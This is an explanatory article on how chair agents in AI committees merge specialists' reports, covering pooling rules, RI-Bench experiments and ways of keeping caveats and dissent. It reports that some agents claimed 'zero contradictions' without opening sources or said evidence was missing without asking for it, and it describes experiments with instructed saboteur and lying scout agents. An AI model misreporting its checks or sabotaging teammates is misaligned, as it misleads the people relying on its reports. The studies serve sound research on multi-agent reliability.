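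The transcripts show how teams failed to use their expert's knowledge. In one, the expert refused to rank a portable heater higher because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon in temperature-controlled suits. A teammate acknowledged the argument but proposed eighth place as a compromise. In the Moon exercise and one other, teams whose non-experts proposed more compromises did worse, although in the yacht exercise the link was too weak to be sure of. Error also increased as teams grew from two to four to eight members.

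These exercises used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which are weak by current standards. Pappu and colleagues also tested mixed teams, some with stronger models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five exams. They write in their abstract that teams lost up to 41.1 percent even when they knew who the expert was, but their results don't support this, because the losses of 6.3 to 41.1 percent are for teams that did not know. The losses are also measured against an imaginary team that is right whenever any of its members is, and no real model performs that well.

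Teams that weren't told which member was strongest on each question scored half a point to two points below the best single model on four exams and 10.5 points below it on a mathematics exam. When they were told, teams beat the best single model on four of the five exams. This was a large advantage, because the researchers used the answer key to identify the strongest member, whereas a real chair has to judge that for itself.

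Compromise also protects a team from sabotage. When the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the others, the team's results barely changed. The team's tendency to compromise weakened the saboteur's influence, just as it had weakened the expert's.

These teams had no chair, and their members negotiated with each other, unlike specialists who write separate reports. But a chair told to "find a consensus" could make the same kind of compromise by itself. If the water specialist expects July flow to fall by 30 percent and an agronomist guesses 10, a merged figure of 20 gives the guess as much weight as the specialist's estimate. The chair should use the figure from the specialist in the relevant field and depart from it only for a stated reason. This rule gives less protection against a bad specialist, so someone should check the figures that matter most.

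### When one specialist knows something the others don't

Suppose the specialist who put the risk of a water shortage at 0.1 had found an approved plan for a reservoir upstream, and the other two hadn't. The right answer may then be close to 0.1. A vote would give the wrong answer, and both pools would give a risk between 0.4 and 0.5, because these rules use only the specialists' numbers and leave out the reservoir plan.

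In the hidden-profile tasks psychologists use to study groups, the facts everyone shares point to the wrong answer and facts held by single members point to the right one. In August 2026, Anthropic reported such a test, in which groups of four agents discussed two options, for example in hiring or buying property, and then voted. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 percent of 400 episodes. Groups running on other Claude models did so in 17 to 36 percent, worse than chance because the shared facts misled them. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

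So the chair should collect the facts behind each verdict and judge them together, as the single agent did. This works only if the specialists' reports include the decisive facts, which they sometimes leave out.

Conversely, a chair that believes every lone report can be misled by one unreliable specialist. In another Anthropic test, an agent used reports from four scouts to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5 still made about 85 percent of its routing decisions correctly, while Claude Sonnet models fell to 62 percent.

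Telling a chair to be more trusting might help it in the first test and hurt it in the second because, as Anthropic points out, changing the overall level of trust makes one of the two problems worse. The chair has to judge each claim by whether the claim can be checked. It can look up a reservoir plan by its document number, for example, but it can't do the same for "my experience suggests a low risk".

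The scout test also suggests asking specialists some of the same questions, which adds little work. For example, if the water specialist and the agronomist are both briefed to report average July rainfall, a mistake by one of them may show up as a contradiction. This works better when the two run on different models.

### A chair that looks for new evidence

The AIA Forecaster, a system from the investment firm Bridgewater, has a supervisor agent that does this kind of checking. Ten agents each search the news and estimate the probability of an event. The supervisor reads their reasoning, identifies where they disagree and runs its own searches, for instance to check a claim or find how often similar events happen. It then gives a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change as high, medium or low. The new forecast replaces the plain average only if that confidence is high.

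Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, compared this with other ways of merging on 498 questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25.

| How the system merged ten forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor picks the best one | 0.1191 |
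| Supervisor reads them and writes a new one | 0.1168 |
| Plain average | 0.1140 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| Supervisor searches, and overrides the average only when confident | 0.1125 |

A single forecast scored between 0.118 and 0.120, so averaging accounted for most of the improvement and the supervisor's searches added a little more. A supervisor that only read the forecasts did worse than a simple average. Alur and colleagues found that it gave outliers too much weight. An outlier sometimes comes from the one agent that knows about the reservoir, but a supervisor that can't search has no good way to tell.

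The AIA Forecaster's last step pushes forecasts away from 0.5, because language models tend to hedge. It multiplies the log-odds by the square root of 3, which turns 0.6 into about 0.67. Applied to the plain average, this improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than the supervisor's. The full system also scored 0.1076, so it isn't clear that the supervisor still helps after this correction. A policy team would need to test the correction before using it, because it makes a forecast on the wrong side of 0.5 worse.

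With that score, the AIA Forecaster was statistically indistinguishable from expert human forecasters, who scored 0.1110. On a harder set of questions, it did worse than prediction markets. The researchers could look up the outcome of every event, and the agents all had the same task, unlike a committee's specialists. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a later system that is more like a committee. It splits each question into several angles, sends an agent to research each one, and merges their reports into one forecast.

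### Matching the rule to the conflict

| Conflict | What the chair does first | If the conflict remains |
|---|---|---|
| Scope or definitions | Asks both specialists the same question | Reports the two answers separately |
| Facts | Opens the sources | Uses the better-sourced figure, or works through both |
| Forecasts | Looks for a fact that only one specialist had | Averages the probabilities |
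| Values | Checks that the forecasts agree | Leaves the choice to the decision-maker |

For forecasts, an equal-weight linear pool is the best default. It is easy to explain, it limits the damage from one overconfident specialist, and the AIA Forecaster's results show that it is hard to beat. The logarithmic pool is worth considering if specialists can justify their near-certain answers. Earned weights are worth the effort if the committee will face many similar questions and the team can write about 50 good test questions for each field.

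A vote is suitable when several agents of similar ability must choose among a few fixed answers, such as which of three legal categories a project belongs to. It isn't suitable for settling a conflict of values, because the specialists weren't chosen to represent anyone. Discussion is most useful for exchanging facts, after each specialist has given a first forecast.

In the river example, the chair would first ask the specialist who answered 0.1 for its reasons, and then look up the reservoir plan. If the government has funded it, the chair sends the document to the other two specialists, who might each lower their forecasts to 0.2, bringing the average to 0.17. If the government cancelled the plan last year, the first specialist might raise its forecast to 0.6, bringing the average to 0.63. Averaging the original answers would have given 0.47 in both cases.

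## How well chairs weigh, verify and relay what they are told

A real chair might never look for the reservoir plan, and readers of its merged assessment might not notice. A chair that only counted the specialists on each side can reach the same conclusion as one that weighed their arguments, and write it up just as fluently.

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RI-Bench, a test for this problem. The test keeps a case fixed and changes one property of the material that a senior agent receives. If the agent's decisions then shift consistently in one direction, the change probably caused the shift.

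### Three duties from three institutions

The cases come from institutions whose rules give a senior person a duty towards other people's material:

- Weighing: at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, an area chair weighs the reviewers' arguments about a paper and recommends accepting or rejecting it. A program chair then makes the final decision.
- Verifying: a judge at the US Supreme Court checks the lawyers' statements against the record of the case.
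- Relaying: the chair of a UK parliamentary committee reports the witnesses' evidence along with its caveats.

Eight models played these senior roles in 12,392 runs, using read-only tools to open the case files. One version of the prompt gave only the role and the task, and the other added a list of duties, such as judging arguments by the quality of their evidence instead of counting votes.

The reviews, legal arguments and witness statements were fixed in advance, so a chair couldn't ask anyone a question. This setup is closer to EarthLink's one-way committee than to a committee with follow-up questions. Xie and colleagues also didn't test a model that received the same documents without a senior role. A single agent summarising the same evidence might make the same mistakes, so the results can't show that a committee is worse than one agent, but a team can still use them to decide what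 to fix in its chair.

### Three generic reviews against one specific one

The main weighing test used 118 papers, of which ICLR had accepted 58 and rejected 60. For each paper, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote two sets of four reviews. Specific reviews cited the paper's content, while generic ones followed a template. In the control set, three specific reviews argued for ICLR's decision and one generic review argued against it. In the other set, one specific review argued for the decision and three generic reviews argued against it.

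Chairs sided with the specific majority in 99 percent of control cases. They sided with the generic majority 48 percent of the time, or 28 percent when the prompt listed their duties.

The 48 percent includes cases in which the chair would have disagreed with ICLR anyway. When shown only the paper, the models disagreed with ICLR's decision 31 percent of the time, so the reviews account for about 17 of the 48 percentage points. With the duties listed, chairs followed the generic majority 28 percent of the time, slightly less often than they disagreed with ICLR from the paper alone (34 percent).

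Removing every numeric score from the reviews reduced how often chairs followed the majority by only 3 points, so chairs were responding mainly to the reviews' arguments. When two specific reviews opposed two generic ones, chairs favoured the specific side, whichever it was, more than their reading of the paper alone would predict. But they followed generic majorities more often as those majorities grew. In a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, chairs followed a generic majority of two to one in 28 percent of cases, three to one in 53 percent and four to one in 62 percent. With the duties listed, the figures were 24, 27 and 37 percent. A committee of ten can produce a much larger majority than any of these.

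It's less clear that the chairs were wrong to follow the majority. ICLR's decision isn't a sure guide to a paper's quality, and the lone reviewer may not have had the better case. In a small pilot, two machine-learning annotators checked reviews of four papers. Both found the dissenter's individual points accurate more often than the majority's, but one judged the majority's overall case better grounded on all four papers, and the other on three. So 48 percent isn't a rate of bad decisions. There is much stronger evidence that the reviews changed the chairs' decisions. Across both prompts, 621 of 1,878 paired decisions switched from ICLR's decision to the generic majority's when the reviews changed, and only 5 switched in the opposite direction.

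Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, found a similar tendency to follow the majority on questions with known answers. One agent read five others' opinions and gave the final answer, while some of the five had been instructed to argue for a wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two misleading agents, but accuracy collapsed when three of the five were misleading. Longer arguments were also more persuasive. On some questions, lengthening a single wrong argument from one sentence to three paragraphs cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B by about 10 points. Most of the models were small or old, but because the questions had known answers, there is no doubt that following the misleading majority was a mistake.

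A second chair did little to correct the first. RI-Bench's program chair had the paper and all the reviews, yet it agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 decisions with a generic majority. Even when prompted to override recommendations based only on a vote count, it agreed in 891 of 939. A team that wants a second opinion on the merged assessment should probably get it from someone who hasn't read the chair's draft.

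### Checking a fact against the record

To test whether chairs verify what they are told, the researchers changed one procedural fact, usually the lower court's decision, in one side's argument in each of 120 Supreme Court cases, but left the case record correct. Only 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9 percent, repeated the false fact as true.

Three human annotators disagreed about which rulings had repeated the error, but the estimated rate was fairly low whichever labels were used. It ranged from under 1 to 13 percent, and was about 1 percent based on the majority label.

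The result is encouraging, but the test made checking easy. The prompt required the judge to begin by stating what the lower court had held, and most of the planted errors concerned that holding. The correct record was in the same folder. Xie and colleagues point out that some models may also have remembered the case from training.

Most rulings stated the correct fact without mentioning the lawyer's mistake. Only 9 percent named and rejected the mistake, rising to 25 percent when the duties were listed. If a policy chair replaces a wrong rainfall figure without saying so, the merged assessment will contain the right figure, but the specialist's yield estimate may still depend on the wrong one. The chair needs to report the error and ask the specialist to redo the estimate.

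Chairs seem much less likely to check a claim when checking takes an extra step. In more than 2,500 recorded runs, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* found no case of an agent reopening a source to test another agent's factual claim. One lead agent accepted website text quoted by a colleague and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sites. Another agent wrote that an expert report in an antitrust case had not been provided, but it had never contacted the colleague who had the report.

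These agents worked in separate environments, often for different clients, and included recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The study also relied partly on automatic tagging, which could have missed some checks, and it doesn't estimate how common each failure is. Still, it gives a good reason not to treat 2.9 percent as a policy chair's error rate. A chair that receives only summaries has no record in its folder to compare them with.

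### What happens to caveats

For the relaying test, the researchers took evidence from 120 parliamentary inquiries and chose one main claim from each of two opposing witnesses. They rewrote each claim to include two caveats, such as a sample size, a limited region or period, or a warning that the result was provisional. They then looked for the claims in the chair's report.

Chairs cited 877 of the 1,920 claims, and 47 percent of those had lost both caveats. When the duties were listed, chairs cited 1,054 claims, and 33 percent of those had lost both. A claim that kept only one caveat counted as a success, so the share that lost at least one was higher.

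Among the 723 claims that appeared under both prompts, the share that lost their caveats fell from 46 to 33 percent, so citing different claims does not explain all of the improvement. The duties restored caveats to 139 of these claims, while 51 lost caveats they had kept before.

The exact rates are uncertain because people disagree about what counts as keeping a caveat. Suppose a witness reports a survey of 40 farms and the chair writes that "early evidence suggests" the same result. One reader might accept that as a caveat, while another might object that the sample size is missing. When three annotators labelled a sample of reports, their figures for cited claims that had lost both caveats ranged from 14 to 85 percent. Their majority view matched the automatic judge's 47 percent in that sample, but this doesn't establish 47 percent as the rate for chairs in general. The benefit of the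 duties also looks smaller by the annotators' labels, at about 8 points by their majority view and between 0 and 8 by their individual labels, compared with 14 by the automatic judge's.

Other work supports the idea that caveats disappear. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a short news article through chains of 100 agents running on a Gemini model, each told to share the important parts. Hedged wording had a half-life of one step, while the place name survived in every chain. The article contained only two hedges, so the half-life is a rough figure.

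A second experiment started with ten texts that made the same points with very different degrees of certainty. By the end of the chains, all ten sounded moderately confident. A chair that does this could make a speculative claim and a well-established one sound equally reliable. Readers may not notice, since people in the study rated texts from the end of the chains as more credible and polished than the originals, even though they remembered fewer facts from them.

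Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, reports a result that seems to contradict this. A strong model kept at least 97.3 percent of the facts in twelve-fact briefs over six handovers, whatever the format. When told to convey every fact and keep names, numbers and codes word for word, it kept every fact. The facts were roles, quantities, deadlines and prohibitions, so the test didn't cover hedges. Zeng's agents also had to pass on the complete brief, whereas Ghafouri and Ferrara's had to pick out what was important. A strong model probably can copy a caveat accurately, but loses it when choosing what to include.

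Accurate copying also preserves mistakes. When Zeng inserted a wrong name into briefs passed on by a much weaker model, the name survived in 83 to 100 percent of the chains, depending on the format. Copying therefore helps keep caveats, but the facts still need to be checked.

### Which models make better chairs

This table gives the results for each model, first without and then with the duties in the prompt. The capability rank comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten evaluations.

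| Model | Capability rank | Followed the generic majority | Cited claims that lost both caveats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 20% → 19% | 20% → 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 51% → 25% | 34% → 25% |
| GLM-5.3 | 3 | 71% → 33% | 57% → 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4 (tied) | 47% → 30% | 44% → 26% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4 (tied) | 43% → 23% | 65% → 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 38% → 29% | 48% → 29% |
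| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7 | 50% → 36% | 45% → 33% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 8 | 66% → 27% | 60% → 61% |

Claude Opus 5 followed the generic majority as often as it disagreed with ICLR when it read only the paper, so the reviews did not measurably push it toward the majority. GLM-5.3 followed the majority 47 percentage points more often than its reading of the paper alone would predict.

Xie and colleagues average the success rates on the three duties into one score. When the prompt didn't state the duties, scores ranged from 0.55 for GLM-5.3 to 0.86 for Claude Opus 5. General capability doesn't reliably predict the order. GLM-5.3 ranks above five of the other models on the capability index, but all five made better chairs. Capability may still help, since the rank correlation between the index and the average score is about 0.5, or about 0.8 without GLM-5.3. Eight models are too few to settle this,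 so a team should test a model as a chair before using it as one.

How much a prompt helps can also depend on the software around the model. On a set of difficult cases, a prompt listing the duties raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's average score by 0.26 in DeepSeek's own agent software but by only 0.02 in the software used for the main experiment.

### What stating the duties changes

| Outcome, all eight models | Role and task only | With duties |
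|---|---|---|
| Follows a generic majority against ICLR's decision | 48% | 28% |
| Follows a specific majority in line with ICLR's decision | 99% | 91% |
| Repeats the planted error | 3% | 3% |
| Names and rejects the planted error | 9% | 25% |
| Cites a witness's main claim | 46% | 55% |
| Loses both caveats from a cited claim | 47% | 33% |

The second row shows that, as a side effect, chairs that knew their duties rejected well-argued majorities more often. GPT-5.6 Sol's agreement with those majorities fell from 99 to 84 percent. The area chair's prompt included instructions to engage with minority concerns and to resist the reviewers' sentiment, but no warning against giving a weak dissent too much weight.

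Measured against ICLR's decisions, the duties gain about 21 points when a generic majority is wrong and lose about 8 when a specific majority is right, so they help overall only if more than about 28 percent of majorities are wrong. In a separate set of 119 papers with real three-to-one splits, the majority disagreed with ICLR's decision 22 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because real majorities are rarely all generic or all specific, but it suggests that telling a chair to pay more attention to dissent could make it perform worse. Anthropic gave a similar warning about changing an agent's overall level of trust.

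### Instructions for a chair

Hiding the size of the majority may be safer than telling the chair to resist the majority. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, kept one argument for each distinct answer, however many agents had given it, and rewrote the arguments in the same plain style. The common style made the judging models somewhat more accurate overall. When the judges still disagreed, the researchers asked each one again, showing it two arguments for a rival answer and one for its own choice.

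In tests of this second step, judges abandoned 59.8 percent of their wrong choices but only 19.1 percent of their right ones. If a judge's first choices are right 60 percent of the time, about two-thirds of the choices it abandons will have been wrong. The experiment used small models and competition mathematics, so a policy team should treat a changed answer as a reason to recheck the evidence rather than simply adopt the new answer.

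RI-Bench's duties also left out some instructions that a policy chair needs. The parliamentary chair's list told it to separate uncertain evidence from established findings, but didn't mention sample sizes, periods or regions. A prompt for a policy chair could be more direct:

Before reading the reports, the chair should write down what the shared documents suggest and how sure it is. It should then list each distinct conclusion once, with the best evidence for it, and leave out how many specialists reached it. It should accept or reject each conclusion on its evidence, without favouring it because most specialists share it or because only one does. For every figure that could change the conclusion, the chair should open the source and copy the figure from there. If a report has the figure wrong, the chair should name the error and ask the specialist to redo whatever depends on it. Before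 drafting, it should copy each claim it plans to use into a table, with its caveats word for word, and then keep those caveats with the claim in the draft. Before writing that evidence is missing, it should ask the specialist most likely to have it.

Nobody has tested this prompt as a whole. The first instruction borrows from RI-Bench's paper-only control and lets a person see how much the reports changed the chair's view. The table of claims relies on models being better at copying than at choosing what to keep. The chair can use the table later when wording the caveats for readers, and it should also include each specialist's stated confidence. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found in small experiments that passing on a signal of uncertainty made the receiving models less overconfident.

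The team should use software to enforce whatever checks can be automated. In the runs that *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* examined, factual checks happened only where the system required them. A program can reject a draft until the chair has opened the source for every important figure, and it can flag any claim whose caveats appear in the table but not in the text. It can't check whether the chair weighed the arguments well, so a person should use the time saved to read the strongest dissent.

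## Stating disagreement and uncertainty in the merged assessment

Suppose a ministry is deciding whether to fund an irrigation scheme near Moscow. Its officials need to know what the specialists agree on, where and why they differ, how sure each of them is, and what evidence would settle the matter. EarthLink's chair has to report agreements, disagreements and key uncertainties, but it could do that by writing "experts disagree about future water supply", which wouldn't help the ministry decide.

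### Doubt within each estimate and spread between them

Two committees, each with three specialists, estimate how the projected climate will change wheat yields. Each specialist gives a central estimate and a standard deviation, which measures how far the true value could easily be from that estimate. In committee A, the central estimates are −14, −8 and −2 percent, each with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. In committee B, all three central estimates are −8 percent, each with a standard deviation of 5 points.

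If the chair pools the three forecasts with equal weights, the variance of the pooled forecast (the square of its standard deviation) has two parts:

total variance = average variance within the forecasts + variance between the central estimates

The identity holds because a value's difference from the overall mean equals its difference from its specialist's estimate plus that estimate's difference from the overall mean. Squaring the sum gives the two parts and a cross term, which averages to zero because each specialist's forecast is centred on that specialist's estimate.

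| | Within | Between | Total | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee A | 1 | 24 | 25 | −8%, standard deviation 5 |
| Committee B | 25 | 0 | 25 | −8%, standard deviation 5 |

A chair that reports only the last column gives the ministry the same forecast in both cases, although the ministry should respond differently. In committee A, each specialist is nearly certain, and at most one can be right. One of them has probably used a different baseline or rainfall figure, and a few questions may reveal which one. In committee B, all the specialists are uncertain. Asking them again won't help, but field trials or a better crop model might.

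The merged assessment should give each specialist's estimate and range as well as the pooled forecast. The total uncertainty will still be too small if the specialists share an error, because a shared error doesn't increase the spread between their estimates.

### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a standard vocabulary for uncertainty. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales, and *Uncertainty* (2022), a scholarly book chapter, describes the panel as still using two.

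The first scale expresses confidence in a finding, from very low to very high. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both ratings, but no formula converts them into a confidence level. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report the two ratings without assigning a confidence level.

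The second scale gives the probability of an outcome:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges for likelihood terms overlap, so "likely" can describe anything from a two-in-three chance to a certainty. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer an explicit range, such as 90 to 95 percent, where the evidence supports one. They also say that report authors should have high or very high confidence before attaching a likelihood to an event, and should never use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

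Both rules matter for the river near Moscow, where three specialists put the probability of a July water shortage at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7. The average is 0.47, which the chair could report as "about as likely as not" in the IPCC's likelihood terms, but that would hide the fact that one specialist thinks a shortage very unlikely and another thinks it likely. Until the chair finds out whether the upstream reservoir will exist, it should report the three numbers with their reasons and leave out the IPCC's terms.

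Some of the guidance applies unchanged to a committee of agents. Each finding should have a "traceable account", a description of the evidence and agreement behind it. Where one finding depends on another, authors should rate their confidence in each separately. A chair might have high confidence that yields will fall if July rainfall drops by a tenth, but low confidence that rainfall will drop that much. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that members write down their own assessments before any discussion. A committee already has a record of these assessments if it keeps every specialist's first report.

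### Agreement among copies of one model

The agreement rating is harder to carry over. Agreement among scientists is evidence because they trained in different places, work with different data and can build a reputation by proving a colleague wrong. EarthLink's ten specialists all run on GPT-5 and work from the same climate report. If all ten predict that harvests will fall, their agreement shows what GPT-5 tends to conclude from that report. If their errors are as correlated as those Coburn and colleagues measured, the ten provide only about as much evidence as 1.5 independent specialists, so even a unanimous panel may be wrong.

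Shared errors can also make a weak result look statistically significant. Hossain and colleagues used panels of AI judges to decide which of two systems was better. In up to 28 percent of comparisons, the difference was significant when they treated the judges as independent but not when they allowed for shared errors.

The chair should rate agreement by comparing independent sources, such as field trials by different teams, separately built crop models or human experts. It can still report that the specialists agreed if it describes them accurately, for example by writing that "five AI specialists, running on one model and reading the same climate report, all expect lower yields". "Experts agree that yields will fall" would mislead a reader who pictures five scientists.

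### A dissent that the public version lost

In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, a classified joint assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the evidence did not make a compelling case, and the estimate printed this dissent among its key judgements.

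The bureau also doubted that Iraq wanted a shipment of aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. The Energy Department agreed about the tubes but accepted that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. Readers of the classified estimate could therefore see which agencies disagreed and about what.

The public paper that followed within days included some specialists' view that the tubes were for conventional weapons, but left out the names of their agencies. It also omitted the State Department's broader dissent on the nuclear programme and an Air Force dissent about the purpose of Iraq's drones. Several sentences that had begun with "we judge" became plain statements of fact. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in its 2004 report on prewar intelligence that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

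Even the classified version misplaced one dissent. The State Department's bureau thought reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa were highly dubious, but according to the Senate committee, its dissent was accidentally placed in the section on aluminium tubes, so someone who read only the passage about uranium would have missed it.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The dissenters were right about that, but a record of dissent does not show who is right. The same State Department bureau did not dissent from the judgement, also wrong, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

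A policy committee's full assessment will probably be shortened into a summary, a minister's briefing and a press release. Each dissent should appear next to the claim it disputes, labelled with the field it comes from. Any shorter version that keeps the claim should also keep the dissent.

### Summaries that claim more than their sources

Language models tend to make this kind of change without being asked. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examines ten language models' 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles for three ways of broadening a result: dropping the limits on whom it covers, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation.

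One trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for this group, but left out the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

For summaries of 100 medical articles, the odds of containing a broad conclusion were almost five times as high when a model wrote the summary as when a human expert did. Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies often made broad conclusions more common. The share of abstracts for which ChatGPT-4o added one rose from 48 to 61 percent, and DeepSeek's share rose from 29 to 67 percent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 14 to 8 percent.

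Peters and Chin-Yee counted a change from "reduced" to "reduces" as broader and didn't check whether the evidence justified the wider claim, so these aren't rates of false statements. The models they tested are also old now. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, measuring instead whether a rewritten sentence sounds more or less certain than the original. When five models paraphrased scientific findings, between 38 and 64 percent of their sentences changed in certainty. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

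Larger models also changed how certain findings sounded when they rewrote them as news. Claude Opus 4.7 did this to 56 percent of findings and GPT-5.4 to 46 percent. GPT-5.4 weakened claims about twice as often as it strengthened them, so a chair may also understate a solid finding. The exact rates are uncertain because another language model judged the rewrites, and people agreed only weakly with each other about which sentence sounded more certain.

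The two studies' findings on remedies conflict. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions at a temperature of 0, the least random setting, whereas Belem and colleagues found more distortion at that setting. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for summaries, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the worst models at preserving certainty when rewriting news. A team can't rely on either remedy without testing its own chair.

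An explicit instruction to preserve certainty helps somewhat. Together with instructions to preserve meaning and add nothing unsupported, it cut the share of news sentences with altered certainty from 64 to 42 percent. It also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, but that balance does not help a reader who relies on a single altered sentence.

Readers can add a further distortion by interpreting findings too broadly. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people and two chatbots to rate research findings, some worded without limits, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople rated such claims as more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. If an agronomist agent writes "irrigation raises yields", the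 chair may read it too broadly, and an official may then do the same with the chair's version.

What a specialist reads can make it overconfident. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), for papers in some fields, a model judged the main results to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. The test used one model and one publisher's journals, but giving specialists the full papers for the most important findings is an easy precaution.

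RI-Bench provides similar evidence, since its chairs often dropped both caveats from the claims they cited. The chair should write findings with their quantities, places and dates, as in "yields fell by 6 percent in trials on 40 farms in 2023". Someone should then compare each important sentence with its source. A second model can do a first check but shouldn't make the final decision, because *Sci2Pol* (2025), a benchmark on turning research papers into policy briefs, found that leading models often accepted overstated claims as fully supported.

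### Meta Council's format

Meta Council is a committee system with a format designed to preserve dissent. David Liu, an independent researcher, described it in April 2026 in *Weighted Multi-Expert Synthesis for High-Stakes Decision Support*. Each specialist returns a recommendation, a confidence score from 0 to 1, its main considerations, a list of risks, and "dissenting points", where a reasonable expert might disagree with its own recommendation. A separate model merges the reports into a document with seven parts:

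- an executive summary;
- an analysis arranged by theme;
- points of consensus;
- dissenting views, each with the specialist's name, weight and confidence;
- a table of risks by likelihood and impact;
- a recommended action;
- an overall confidence score.

Naming the dissenter is better than writing "some experts disagree", but the form mixes a specialist's doubts about its own answer with its disagreement with other specialists, the two kinds of uncertainty that the variance identity separates. When the specialists ran on Qwen 2.5 7B, an average of between 4.4 and 5 of the 5 raised dissenting points. If every specialist dissents on every question, the reader can't tell which dissents matter. A policy committee should have separate fields for "what might make me wrong" and "where I disagree with another report", and specialists can fill in the second only after seeing the other reports.

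The tests provide little evidence that the format helps decision-makers. Liu scored open-ended answers by how closely their wording matched a reference answer. On public policy questions, the merged document scored 0.133 and the most confident specialist's report scored 0.103. However, a document that draws on five reports has more chances to include the expected words. No person judged the results. A measure of whether dissents were correct stayed near zero, which Liu attributes to the difficulty of scoring them.

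Multiple-choice questions give clearer results, though on small samples. Across five panels answering the same 20 mixed questions, merging was right 79 percent of the time, voting 74 percent and the most confident specialist 66 percent. On 20 legal questions, the order reversed, with the most confident specialist right 75 percent of the time and merging 50 percent.

The overall confidence score looks unusable. Liu describes the scores as calibrated, meaning that they match how often the answers are right. Yet the merged document's confidence is 0.50 in every row of the published results, whether merging got 75 percent of the answers right or 50 percent, which looks more like a default value than an estimate. Individual specialists' scores could be too high. On one set of questions, the most confident specialist reported an average confidence of 0.89 but was right half the time. A chair should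 check such scores against past questions before it includes them in the assessment.

### The Moscow assessment on one page

The table below shows how a chair could present the Moscow case. The findings are invented because EarthLink's developers describe the case only in outline. Confidence levels follow the IPCC's scale, and probabilities are the specialists' own estimates.

| Claim | Who holds it | Confidence | Caveat | Kind of conflict | What would resolve it |
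|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat yields in 2041–2060 will be 8% lower than in an unchanged climate | Agronomist, food security | Medium: several field trials, but both specialists use one model | Rain-fed winter wheat under intermediate emissions only | Scope, now settled: an earlier "10% gain" compared yields with past harvests | A crop-model run for local soils |
| The river will be too low for the irrigation scheme in a typical July by 2050 | Water (0.7), environment (0.6); infrastructure dissents (0.1) | Low until someone checks the reservoir plan | The dissent assumes that a planned reservoir gets built | Forecast, resting on a disputed fact | The reservoir's current budget and permits |
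| The region has 60,000 hectares of irrigated land | Agronomist; water says 20,000 | Low | The larger figure may include disused equipment | Fact | The land register |
| Farms will lack the workers to use a longer growing season | Rural labour | Low: limited evidence | One provisional survey of 40 farms | None: no other specialist examined it | A regional employment forecast |
| A larger harvest is worth a drier river | Agronomist's report favours the harvest; environment's favours the river | Does not apply | Both expect the same harvest and river flow | Values | A decision by the ministry after consulting residents |

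Only one specialist examined the question in the fourth row, so the lack of dissent there doesn't show agreement. The second row matters most to the ministry, and the official who reads it knows which document to request. If the chair had written only "moderate risk of water shortages", the official would not have learned about the dissent or how to settle it.

### Whether dissent paralyses readers

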